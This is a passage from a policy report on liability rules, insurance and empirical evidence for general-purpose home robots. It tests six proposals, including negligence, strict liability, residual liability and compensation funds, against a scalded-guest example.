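Owners can often prevent accidents more easily than the developer can, for instance by putting the lid on the pot. If the developer always paid and could never recover money from a careless owner, owners would have less reason to take care. *Liability for Robots* proposes a combination of rules to address this (discussed in the section on choosing a liability rule). However, the easiest way to prevent a burn can change with the technology. Once a robot can fit lids reliably, one software update may prevent more burns than asking thousands of owners to remember the lid.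 The bystander's care matters less, because a guest with her back to the robot can do almost nothing to avoid being burned.

Customers also put some pressure on developers to make robots safer. A robot that scalds guests will probably scald its owner too, so buyers should prefer safer ones. But Shavell's survey shows that this pressure works only if buyers can tell how safe each company's robots are. If they know only the average risk, a careful developer can't charge more than a careless one. Buyers may also care less about a passer-by's safety than their own.

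A single fault can affect the whole fleet. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-ten chance of a bad update that causes 200 accidents, and that the robots otherwise hurt nobody. The average is still 20 accidents and 8.0 million of harm a year, but a bad year causes 80 million of harm. A developer with 10 million in assets would buy A if the accidents came steadily. Here it can lose at most its 10 million in a bad year, which averages 1 million a year, so spending 3 million every year on A would cost more than it could save.

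If different companies build the robot and its AI model, the model developer may also spend too little. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. The firms pay for accidents, but the provider can charge them more if its model is safer. The provider may still underinvest because it pays for the safety work before negotiating its fees and then receives only part of the benefit.

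Suppose only the model developer can carry out measure A, which costs it 3 million and saves the robot makers 4.8 million in claims. If the two sides later split that saving equally, the developer gets 2.4 million and loses 600,000 by making its model safer. A contract signed beforehand could fix this if the robot makers could check the work. Tsoy finds that making the provider liable gives similar results. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and nobody has tested it on robots.

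### What insurers can and cannot price

Insurers have begun to cover robots despite having very little claims history. In China, CPIC sells policies for humanoid robots that cover injuries to third parties, according to (Re)in Asia. EHangzhou's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025) describes similar cover from PICC. Japan's Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire planned to start selling insurance for AI robots in November 2026, at premiums about 20% above those for conventional industrial cover, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026).

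The first British household policy for humanoids went on sale that autumn, according to the companies behind it. Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026) says that the policy covers the owner's liability if the robot injures someone, and that domestic robots should reach British homes from 2027. The insurer therefore set its prices before it had any British claims to base them on. Liability insurance normally pays only when the policyholder is legally liable, so the policy might not pay an injured guest if the owner had been careful.

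Insurers can already measure how much a robot works. CPIC charges by the day, week or month, so premiums rise with the activity level. The American insurer Lemonade charges Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile while the car's self-driving software is on, according to PYMNTS. The discount shows that insurers can reward technology they believe is safer if they have the data. *When the metal colleague gives a shove* (2026), from the German insurer ERGO, predicts that the data robots record about their use and surroundings will also help with pricing.

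The developer's care is harder to measure. Shavell observed in 1986 that an insurer can easily check whether a power company has installed a safety device, but not how well the company trains its staff. An insurer could likewise check a robot's fixed speed limit more easily than the quality of its model's training. PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots* adds that the same robot can carry different risks in two warehouses, and that its software may change after the insurer has written the policy. A flat 20% surcharge on every AI robot would give developers no reason to make safer ones.

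Faults that spread across a fleet are the hardest to price. If accidents happen independently, an insurer covering the 10,000 robots can expect roughly 11 to 29 claims in most years. With the risk of the bad update, it would collect 8.0 million a year in premiums and occasionally owe 80 million in claims. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) concludes that when many policyholders rely on one AI model, their losses are no longer independent, and customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) considers this risk low or manageable for now, but expects it to grow quickly as businesses come to depend on a few model developers.

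Many insurers are avoiding AI risks altogether. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 American insurers applied to exclude AI from their policies in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25–50 million, less than the bad update would cost. Axis, one of the insurers that cover autonomous robots, will pay for injuries caused by AI navigation failures, but PYMNTS notes that the Axis policy doesn't protect every company that might be liable.

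If an insurance policy excludes these injuries, a rich developer has a strong reason to prevent accidents because it must pay every claim itself. A developer with few assets has less reason to, because it is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay what a court awards, and the injured bystander may go unpaid.

PYMNTS counts 38 US states that set liability insurance rules for self-driving vehicles. Minimum coverage ranges from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. For delivery robots, Arizona's minimum is $100,000. No state appears to require insurance for home humanoids.

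Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that insurance reduces accidents only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that being insured encourages. He expects it to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, and much less with small risks. Scalding one guest, who is not a customer, would not be a catastrophe, but a bad update that burned 200 people would be closer to the cases where he expects insurance to help most.

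Premiums depend on how much courts award as well as on how many people get hurt. *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports an underwriter's warning that lower injury rates may not reduce robotaxi companies' liability losses in American courts. If so, a developer that halves its accidents might see its premium fall only slightly.

Gallagher Re, which arranges insurance for insurers, wants evaluators to test AI systems under real-world conditions and repeat the tests as developers update their models, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. For a home robot, an insurer could run the spill test described earlier on each new version and raise the premium if it did worse than the last one. If the developer let the insurer test the software before release, it would pay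 more for a careless update before anyone was burned.

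## What happened when liability rules changed?

No study has measured whether liability makes general-purpose robots safer. Studies of other industries partly support the economic model in the previous section. Companies often respond to liability by investing in research, and sometimes in safety, but high or unpredictable costs can drive them out of a market.

### Research spending and the cost of lawsuits

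Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers by what they paid for liability insurance in the early 1980s. Average liability costs raised research intensity (research spending relative to company size) by 15%, so a company that would otherwise spend 2% of its sales on research would spend 2.3%. Very high liability costs lowered research intensity.

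Some of the extra money probably went into safer designs. In their review of this evidence, *Punishing Robots*, Galasso and Luo (2019) note that the link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes. However, the study compared companies instead of following a change in the law, and companies that do a lot of research may also make newer, riskier products that cost more to insure. Research spending also doesn't measure safety directly, since a robot maker could spend the money on making its robots faster.

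The liability that a product's users face can also affect what manufacturers develop. The same review describes the pair's 2017 study of American states that capped damages for pain and other non-financial losses in medical malpractice cases. Medical device patents fell by 15% after a state introduced a cap, and the drop was largest in fields where patients were most likely to sue. Doctors who faced smaller claims apparently had less reason to buy monitors and other equipment that helps prevent mistakes. The most valuable patents did not decline, so the lost inventions may have been modest.

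A care home that has to pay when a robot burns someone would have a reason to buy robots that detect hot liquids. Liability may affect private owners less than it affects doctors, because doctors know that patients sue, while few people have heard of a claim against a robot's owner.

### Small aircraft after 1994

American sales of small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits, some over planes they had built decades earlier. Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which barred most claims against the manufacturer once a plane was 18 years old.

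Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) used this age limit to study how owners and pilots behave when they can no longer sue. The manufacturers had designed these planes long before and could do little to change them, so any sudden change in accidents probably came from the people using them. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's summary of the study, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

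An earlier version, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. It compared planes over 18 with younger ones before and after the Act, allowing for differences in age, model and use, and found a drop of 11.2%. The drop was 11.6% for planes that turned 18 after the Act passed. When the researchers repeated the test as if the Act had passed in 1987, they found no drop, which makes a coincidence less likely.

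Owners and pilots flew less and took more care. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which was already uncommon, fell by 67%. Pilots were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans, and owners were more likely to have their planes inspected. The evidence for these precautions is weaker because it comes only from planes that had accidents. The 2008 version also found that almost the entire drop in accidents was in minor ones, a result the researchers did not trust.

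The study supports leaving some responsibility with users who can control the danger. The robot's owner can put the lid on the pot or keep the robot out of the dining room while guests are there. But careless pilots risk their own lives, whereas the careless owner in the test case burns a neighbour. The owner has a similar reason to take care only if they expect to pay the neighbour, and their home insurance may cover that payment.

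Robot makers also differ from the aircraft manufacturers because they can change a machine they sold years ago. If a law ended their liability for old robots, owners might take more care, but makers would have less reason to keep sending safety updates. The aircraft study could not measure the effect on updates.

Liability can also make accidents more likely by keeping old machines in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that aircraft manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which they say cut sales of new planes by 90%. Owners kept flying older planes, and this raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy home-built planes, which have more accidents.

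Fuel prices and recessions may explain part of the fall in sales. The 25–35% figure also measures only the effect of older planes, not any design improvements that the lawsuits encouraged. Still, something similar could happen with robots if liability made new ones so expensive that owners kept old ones with poor sensors or built their own around a free AI model.

### Injuries to strangers

The 1994 Act let people who were not aboard a plane keep their right to sue its manufacturer, no matter how old the plane was. The aircraft study therefore cannot show what happens when a manufacturer is no longer liable to bystanders.

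Liability probably matters more for bystanders than for customers. Trout finds mixed evidence that liability makes products safer for buyers, with some studies showing little or no effect. One reason is that customers already put pressure on companies. People who aren't customers lack that influence, and Trout's main example is pollution.

The most relevant study Trout cites is by the economist Judson Boomhower, who in 2019 examined oil and gas companies in Texas. The state had introduced an insurance requirement that made it harder for companies to escape environmental costs by going bankrupt. Small companies then caused less environmental damage and produced less. This fits the previous section's prediction about judgment-proof companies, and a robot start-up with few assets might respond the same way. But its insurer would have trouble judging how safe the robot's AI model is.

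### How implant makers lost their suppliers

Vitek, an American company, made jaw implants that contained a DuPont polymer. The implants began to break up in patients' jaws, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had much more money. An earlier draft of Galasso and Luo (2019), the main study of this episode, counts 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses.

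DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, or about $61,000 per lawsuit. Each implant contained only five cents' worth of its material. The law already protected suppliers of sound materials, much as it later protected the manufacturer of the press that injured McArthur Davis, but DuPont still had to pay to defend itself.

DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and other large suppliers also left the market. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of those that stayed demanded indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance to honour them.

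*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) measures the effect on new inventions. Its 2019 draft compares American patents for implants with those for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, excluding the jaw and breast implants that had caused most of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American companies' patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which had better access to foreign suppliers. DuPont's research on polymers did not decline, because implants were a tiny part of its business.

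In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protected suppliers of implant materials from liability if they had not helped design, test or make the implant and their materials were not defective. Implant patents recovered within four or five years. This is only suggestive evidence that the Act worked, because implant makers had also been finding other suppliers and offering better indemnities.

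The study estimates that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. It cannot establish that the withdrawal did more harm than good, because that figure does not fully account for injuries the devices might have caused.

### Would model developers refuse to supply robot makers?

Galasso and Luo consider AI and robotics natural settings for the same problem, in which a large company supplies many industries, its customers in one of them are small enough to go bankrupt, and the harm is hard to predict. A developer that earns most of its money from chatbots and office software fits this description if it also sells its model to robot start-ups.

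But the developer could raise its price instead of leaving. In the previous section's invented fleet of 10,000 robots, accidents still cause $3.2 million of harm a year after the company adopts measure A. If a separate model developer had to pay 30% of that, it could recover the $960,000 by charging an extra $8 a month per robot, a small addition to the $499 monthly rental.

In one case Tsoy describes, the provider passes its liability on through higher fees, and safety spending does not change. In other cases, the extra liability lowers every company's profits and so limits what they can invest in safety. Unlike the provider in the first case, DuPont could hardly have recovered $61,000 per lawsuit by charging more for five cents' worth of polymer.

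A developer is therefore most likely to withdraw if it can't estimate the cost of claims, or if its income from robots is too small to justify defending even a few lawsuits. It might instead supply only large robot makers that can afford insurance and indemnities. In the implant study, patents fell less at the six companies with the most patents than at the others.

Robot makers have alternatives that implant makers lacked. Figure and 1X develop their own models, and a developer can't take back an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. Google still sells access to models that can control robots, but it bans safety-critical uses, which excludes some of the riskiest work. This could be a mild form of the same withdrawal, though Google does not cite fear of lawsuits as the reason.

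A law like the 1998 Act would not protect a model developer if the model was defective because it routed boiling water past a guest.

### What companies do while patients are suing them

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studied lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves. It followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020 and compared large groups of lawsuits with applications to sell new devices. During the lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, the sued companies became about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of the same type. Competitors that had not been sued also applied less often, but the decline was smaller.

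This decline did not spread to other types of device, and it ended soon after the lawsuits did. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were less likely to be involved in reports of death or injury. The companies did not reduce their patenting, so they seem to have delayed new products without cutting research.

Lawyers' advice may explain some of the delay, because redesigning a product during a lawsuit can give the other side evidence that the old design was defective, although the rules vary by state. A robot maker facing a claim over a burn might hesitate to send an update that slows its robots near people, even though it could prevent more burns. This is less of a problem under the EU's Product Liability Directive, which says that a later update alone does not prove a defect.

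These results come from large companies in an industry where a regulator reviews new products. A robot maker can often change its software without outside approval, so it could respond to a change in liability rules much faster or make a dangerous change more easily.

Companies sometimes improve safety even when courts don't hold them liable. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, also by Galasso and Luo, describes how a Los Angeles hospital disclosed in 2009 that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during brain scans. Courts cleared the scanner manufacturers because hospitals had set up the machines incorrectly. After extensive press coverage, patent applications for radiation safety more than doubled relative to those for other features of such machines.

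Publicity about a scalded guest could likewise push robot makers to improve safety. A researcher who looked only at what happened after a lawsuit might mistake the effect of the publicity for the effect of liability.

### How robot and self-driving companies have behaved

The effects of liability and regulation are hard to separate in the Cruise case. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, California suspended the company's permits and Cruise stopped driverless operations. The Atlas Society's *Innovation on Trial*, which argues that lawsuits can stifle new ideas, calls the risk of litigation "inescapable" here but accepts that it was not the only factor.

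General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, about a thousand times the reported settlement with the injured woman. Losing its permits and the public's trust probably damaged Cruise more than compensating her did.

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure, sued the company in a California federal court on 21 November 2025. He says Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He also alleges that the company had rejected several of his proposals for reducing risks because it wanted to get its humanoids to market quickly.

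Futurism reports that Gruendel says he warned executives that Figure's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. In one alleged incident, a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Gruendel also says that Figure weakened a safety plan after showing it to prospective investors, according to Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing*. Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls* reports that Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed him for poor performance. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public ruling on the claims.

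If Gruendel's account is true, the prospect of injury claims did not outweigh the pressure to sell robots quickly, even at a company that investors had valued at $39 billion two months before he sued. A court could decide why Figure dismissed him without deciding whether its robots are safe. The case could still make internal safety tests public, which would help someone later injured by a similar robot.

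Fear of such evidence can also make companies investigate less. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives the example of cyber insurance, where companies trying to limit their liability sometimes turn to lawyers instead of safety engineers and keep investigation findings secret. A robot maker might similarly avoid writing a report on why a pot spilled, and engineers there and at other companies would then learn less from the accident.

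No robot maker appears to have cited liability or insurance as the reason for a published safety commitment. In 2022 six companies, including Boston Dynamics, Agility and Unitree, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots, but they cited ethics and public trust. The closest commitment comes from a carmaker, Volvo, which said in 2015 that it would accept full liability for its cars when they were driving themselves.

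### What a study of robots would need

A useful study would need data on how many hours robots spend near people, how often they injure someone, and whether that person was a bystander. It would also need the software version, the liability rule that applied, and any claims paid. To find out whether liability had changed the maker's behaviour, researchers would need to know how much it spent on safety and when it introduced measures such as lower speeds near people.

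Comparing new robots with slightly older ones of the same model could miss the effect of the EU's new liability rules, which cover only newly supplied robots. A maker that responds to the rules with a safety update will probably send it to both groups. Accidents would then fall equally in each, and the comparison would show no effect even though the rules had prompted the update.

Comparing companies might work better. Researchers could check whether makers that sell mainly in Europe improved safety more after the rules changed than makers that sell mainly in the United States. The comparison would only be valid if both groups had been improving at the same rate before the change.

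Researchers would also need many more robots. Suppose 10,000 robots injure 20 bystanders a year, as in the invented fleet, and a new rule cuts injuries by 13.6%, the same drop as in the aircraft study. Researchers would need about 800 injuries under the old rule and 700 under the new one to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with the usual statistical test. They would have to follow roughly 400,000 robots for a year under each rule, about ten times as many humanoids as companies shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. Helland and Tabarrok had far more data, since the aircraft they studied had 1,778 accidents in 1993 alone.

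Near misses could provide evidence sooner. Researchers could use a robot's logs to count how often it carries an open pot within half a metre of a seated person, which should happen far more often than a burn. They would still have to show that robots with more near misses also injure more people, and makers would have to share logs that could later help someone sue them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that governments make it easier to report AI incidents anonymously to a public database.

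## Which liability rule would suit general-purpose robots?

The neighbour's burn is a fairly easy case, because an expert can describe a safer way to carry the pot. A harder case shows more clearly how the proposed liability rules differ. Suppose the owner asks the robot to clear the plates. It walks slowly along the tiled edge of the room to stay away from the guests, and its steps happen to match a tapping signal that one guest's assistance dog learned in training. The dog jumps up and pulls the guest over, breaking his hip, and the injury costs him 300,000. The robot was working properly, the instruction was reasonable, and nobody could have foreseen the fall.

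A good rule would compensate injured bystanders, motivate whoever can prevent accidents to do so, cost little to administer, and keep useful robots on the market. Each of the six main proposals falls short on at least one of these goals.

### Leaving it to the courts

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for foundation models, the general-purpose AI models that developers adapt to many tasks. A rule written for one task may not suit another, but courts can ask what reasonable care means for any of them. Negligence also takes more account of benefits the developer can't charge for. If a home robot lets a frail man stay out of a care home, his relatives benefit too, but the maker collects only the rental fee. A strictly liable maker would pay for all the robot's harm while earning only part of its benefit, so it might withdraw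 a robot that was worth having.

The usual objection is that the neighbour can't prove what went wrong inside the model. Casey (2020) replies in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that faulty software has killed people before, and that establishing fault did not require finding the bad line of code. Ramakrishnan would also let a claimant reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model clearly fell short of the safety people can legitimately expect. The neighbour could argue that carrying boiling water close behind a guest clearly falls short of that standard, though a jury might disagree.

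A malfunction rule that depends on what the developer intended can penalize developers for setting safety goals. Developers usually write these goals as outcomes, such as "do not crash". Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns that every failure then departs from the intended design and makes the developer strictly liable, however careful it was. A maker that programmed its robot never to spill on people would pay for every spill, while a rival that set no such goal could say its robot had worked as designed. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". Ramakrishnan's test should avoid most of this problem because it depends on what people can expect from the robot.

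The guest with the dog would get nothing. Yao describes a suggestion that courts judge foreseeability at a general level, so that a maker should foresee that a walking machine might startle an animal. Even then, the guest would have to name a reasonable precaution that the maker had failed to take.

Ramakrishnan accepts that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and wants government or neutral experts to check their work in advance. This deterrent effect is probably strongest under negligence, where a test report about spills can prove that the maker knew of the risk. Under strict liability, the maker owes compensation whether or not it knew.

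### Strict liability for every robot injury

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that companies developing the most advanced AI should be strictly liable, as people who keep tigers or use dynamite are, because their work also creates large risks even when they are careful. A robot folding towels does not create such risks, so this argument does not apply to it.

*Just Strict Liability* makes an argument that fits a dinner party better. People owe care to those around them, and some delegate that care to machines that can't perceive or judge a situation as a human would. Even if delegating was reasonable, they have given up the chance to provide real care themselves, so justice requires them to compensate anyone the machine hurts. On this view, the host who sent a machine behind the neighbour's chair should compensate her. The host should also compensate the guest with the dog, because the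 argument does not depend on foresight.

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, gives three reasons against applying strict liability to all AI harm:

- AI products differ too much. An AI treadmill is far less dangerous than an AI demolition robot.
- Negligence and product liability have a long history of adapting to new technology. Legislators can write special statutes for potential catastrophes, and insurance can compensate most people whom tort law leaves out.
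- No current theory of tort law justifies one system for AI injuries and another for all the rest.

The point about treadmills is the easiest to answer, because strict liability would cost a maker very little if its treadmills hurt hardly anyone. The point about insurance is weaker in practice than in theory, because the neighbour's health insurance may cover her treatment but won't normally pay for her pain.

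The hardest objection to answer is that strict liability for robots would create two separate systems, one for robots and one for people. If the host had carried the pot carefully and spilled it anyway, the neighbour would have no negligence claim, so it seems odd to compensate her because a robot did the same thing. The best reply is that a company can learn from one spill and change 10,000 robots overnight, while a host can only try to be more careful next time. That reply supports strict liability for makers much better than for owners.

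Strict liability still might not cover the guest's broken hip. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), vibrations from blasting frightened mother mink on a fur farm into killing their young. Washington's Supreme Court refused to hold the blasting company strictly liable, because the risk of this kind of harm is not what makes blasting dangerous. To help the guest, a statute would have to cover any injury that a robot's movements cause.

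### The manufacturer pays for what remains

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule they call manufacturer residual liability. Users and victims bear the cost of accidents they carelessly cause, and the manufacturer pays for the rest, even if the robot had no defect. Combined with the way most American states treat shared fault, the rule works like this:

| | Owner careless | Owner careful |
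|---|---|---|
| **Bystander careless** | Owner and bystander share the loss | Bystander bears the loss |
| **Bystander careful** | Owner pays | Robot maker pays |

Guerra and colleagues argue that the manufacturer should pay for accidents that happen even though the owner and bystander were careful. Owners and bystanders have a reason to be careful, because that lets them avoid the loss. Courts find it harder to judge safety research and how often a household uses its robot than to judge care, so these depend on who pays for the remaining accidents. The manufacturer controls the research and can pass the cost on to owners through its prices. Owners would find it much harder to put similar pressure on the manufacturer.

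Their model adds up the costs of accidents and of preventing them as follows:

(wz/r)p(x, y)L + wx + zy + r

Here x and y are the care that the user and the victim take, w and z are how much each of them does the activity, p is the probability of an accident, L is the loss, and r is the manufacturer's spending on research. Because the first term is divided by r, doubling research spending halves the expected harm. Only the first and last terms depend on r, and a manufacturer that pays for the remaining accidents pays both. So the amount of research that is cheapest for the manufacturer is also best for everyone.

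Suppose a manufacturer spends r million on research, and the expected harm is then 16/r million. Spending 2 million leaves 8 million in harm, for a total of 10 million. Spending 4 million leaves 4 million in harm, for a total of 8 million. Spending 8 million leaves 2 million in harm, for a total of 10 million. A manufacturer that pays for the harm chooses to spend 4 million, while one that doesn't would spend as little as it could.

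*Liability or No Liability?* (Parisi, 2023) points out that ordinary product liability, unlike residual liability, gives manufacturers no reason to keep improving a product that has no defect. Under residual liability, competition should also make safer robots cheaper, because their prices would cover fewer claims, so buyers would not need to know which robots were safer. Manufacturers would also have a reason to update old robots or take them back, which is easier if they rent the robots out, as 1X does.

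Careful owners pay for no accidents under this rule, so they might use their robots too much. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to solve this by charging for use. A general-purpose robot would need a different fee for each task. If a robot causes an average of $320 in harm a year, all of it during 1,000 trips with hot liquids, the fee would be 32 cents a trip, and there would be no fee for folding towels.

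The neighbour would not have to prove a defect to be paid, but she could be worse off if the owner was careless. If the owner was negligent in saying "quickly" and that was the main cause of the burn, the owner would have to pay her, and the manufacturer would owe her nothing unless she also had an ordinary product liability claim. She would then depend on the owner's savings or insurance. Guerra and colleagues see an advantage in this rule because manufacturers would install better logs to prove that owners were careless. But the manufacturer would also control those logs while having 300,000 at stake.

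A legislature could fix this by requiring the maker to pay the neighbour first and letting it recover the money from the owner. The owner would have the same reason to be careful, and the maker would bear the risk that the owner couldn't pay.

Residual liability gives the clearest answer for the guest with the dog. He and the owner were both careful, so the maker pays. One such accident a year in a fleet of 10,000 robots would add $2.50 to each monthly rental. Liability gives the maker a reason to change how the robot walks so that the sound does not lead to another fall, although it could not have prevented the first one, which nobody foresaw.

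No country has tried this rule. The economic model behind it assumes a competitive market and treats the manufacturer as a single company, so it does not divide the cost between a robot maker and an AI model developer. It also assumes that the owner has some control over the robot. Guerra and colleagues note that if robots became fully autonomous, the rule would become strict liability for manufacturers, with a defence if the victim was careless.

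### Punitive damages for near disasters

Some disasters would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that such disasters make up most of the expected harm from advanced AI. The threat of having to pay compensation can't deter a company from risking a disaster it couldn't pay for. But the same risky decision may cause a smaller accident first. Weil wants courts to add punitive damages in those smaller cases to reflect the disaster the company risked, so that it pays for the risk before a disaster happens.

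This could work for the invented robot fleet, where the bad update has a one-in-ten chance each year of causing 80 million in harm. If the developer's assets and insurance cover only 50 million, the other 30 million would go unpaid, an average of 3 million a year. Suppose the same hasty testing also causes ten ordinary burns a year. Adding 300,000 to each of those awards would make the developer pay the missing 3 million, and the neighbour would receive 600,000 in total if her burn was one of the ten.

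A company might respond by preventing the small accidents that trigger these payments without making a disaster any less likely. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the risk of the small accident is connected to the risk of disaster. If fitting lids prevents burns but doesn't make updates safer, a burn from an open pot should add little to the award, much less than a burn caused by an untested update.

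Courts would then have to estimate the chance and cost of a disaster that never happened, which is much harder than deciding whether a robot should slow down near a chair. American courts would also have to relax their usual requirement of serious misconduct.

Punitive damages don't determine who gets ordinary compensation. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil combines them with strict liability and with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. The guest with the dog would need the strict liability rule to be compensated for his fall, and he would get no punitive damages because his accident reveals no risk of disaster.

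### Insurance and compensation funds

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue outlines a federal law modelled on workers' compensation for certain physical injuries involving AI. It would set fixed benefits for financial losses and for harm such as pain. Officials would decide claims, and injured people could no longer bring state tort claims for the same harm. Logue argues that, in the right conditions, making businesses pay regardless of fault can prevent accidents better than negligence rules do, spread losses more fairly, and encourage safer inventions.

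The neighbour would give up the chance of full damages for a smaller but more certain payment. If she won $300,000 in an American court, her lawyer might take $100,000, so a fixed benefit of $200,000 would leave her no worse off and spare her the risk of losing the case. But legislators might set the benefits much lower. In Ohio, even the more serious robot injury claims averaged about $48,000.

A fund could also pay the guest with the dog, since officials would only have to decide whether the robot caused his fall. New Zealand has run a much broader scheme since 1974. It pays for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in exchange it bars most lawsuits for compensation.

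Officials could give makers a reason to improve by charging each one according to its injury record, as insurers often do for workers' compensation. That works poorly for most makers of home humanoids, because they are new companies with few robots and no record.

Compulsory liability insurance is easier to introduce and helps when a company lacks the money to pay damages, but it would not help the guest unless the law also made somebody liable regardless of fault. Rachum-Twaig considers even compulsory no-fault insurance inadequate for AI robots.

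*Liability for Robots* raises the possibility of setting aside money for each robot, perhaps from its earnings, to pay claims, with the manufacturer paying anything above that amount. A home robot earns nothing, and an owner saving $27 a month would need more than 900 years to reach $300,000. Owners would have to pool their payments, which amounts to insurance.

### A safe harbour for tested robots

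A safe harbour protects a company from some claims if the company meets set conditions. In 2011 the law professor Ryan Calo proposed broad protection for robot manufacturers, with users buying their own insurance. He was particularly worried about general-purpose robots. If manufacturers may have to pay for the results of uses they can't predict, they will prefer to sell robots that do only a few things.

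A narrower safe harbour would protect a maker from liability only once its robots reached a recognised level of safety. The maker would know in advance what it had to build, courts would not have to review a neural network's decisions, and robots that are safer than people could reach homes sooner. Casey discusses the claim that a safe harbour is needed for simplicity, and calls a blanket one "fatally flawed".

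A maker that has met the standard has little legal reason to go further, even if another cheap precaution would prevent many burns. If the standard didn't mention hot liquids, neither the neighbour nor the guest with the dog would get anything from the maker.

Defenders of a safe harbour could reply that it need not give complete protection. Meeting the standard could create a presumption that the robot was safe, which the neighbour could rebut. The law professor Catherine Sharkey, writing in Lawfare, prefers a system in which regulators review AI products before sale, as they do medicines, and injured people can still bring product liability claims afterwards.

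There is no finished standard for home humanoids that could support a safe harbour. A future safe harbour could cover only the tasks the maker has tested. Passing a spill test would then protect the maker against claims about hot liquids but not about knives or stairs.

### The six rules compared

| Rule | Scalded neighbour | Guest with the dog | Who has a reason to take care | Cost to run | Effect on useful robots |
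|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence and defect law | Paid if she can prove her case | Not paid | Owners and makers, where courts can check | High, because of experts and long lawsuits | Keeps most on the market, but encourages too much use |
| Strict liability for makers | Paid | Paid only if the law covers every kind of injury | Makers, including through research; owners much less | Lower per claim, but more claims | Makers may block risky tasks |
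| Manufacturer residual liability | Paid by the maker, or by a careless owner | Paid by the maker | Makers, owners and bystanders | Moderate, with disputes over owners' carelessness | Fees can discourage wasteful use, but makers may block tasks |
| Weil's punitive damages, with strict liability | Paid, sometimes with a large extra sum | Paid only if strict liability covers his fall | Makers, especially against disasters | High, because courts must estimate disasters | Discourages risky fleets, but costs are hard to predict |
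| Compensation fund | Paid a fixed amount | Paid a fixed amount | Makers, if contributions reflect their records | Low per claim once it exists | Predictable costs |
| Safe harbour | Usually not paid by a maker that met the standard | Not paid | Makers, up to the standard | Low in court, but standards need constant updating | Keeps the most on the market, including some that could cheaply be safer |

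For a home robot, manufacturer residual liability seems the best starting point, if the maker must pay careful bystanders first and carry enough insurance to do so. Both injured guests would be compensated, and owners would still have a reason to put the lid on the pot. Bertolini's single strictly liable operator would achieve nearly the same result, but only for robots the law classed as high-risk. The case for residual liability is theoretical, however, and a maker could avoid much of that liability by restricting the robot's intended uses.

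### Forbidding the task, or refusing it

Guerra and colleagues count using a robot "outside its designed range" as negligence by the user. A maker could therefore sell a robot for housework but forbid owners, in the manual, to use it with hot liquids or near guests, children or pets. Almost every accident would then be the owner's fault.

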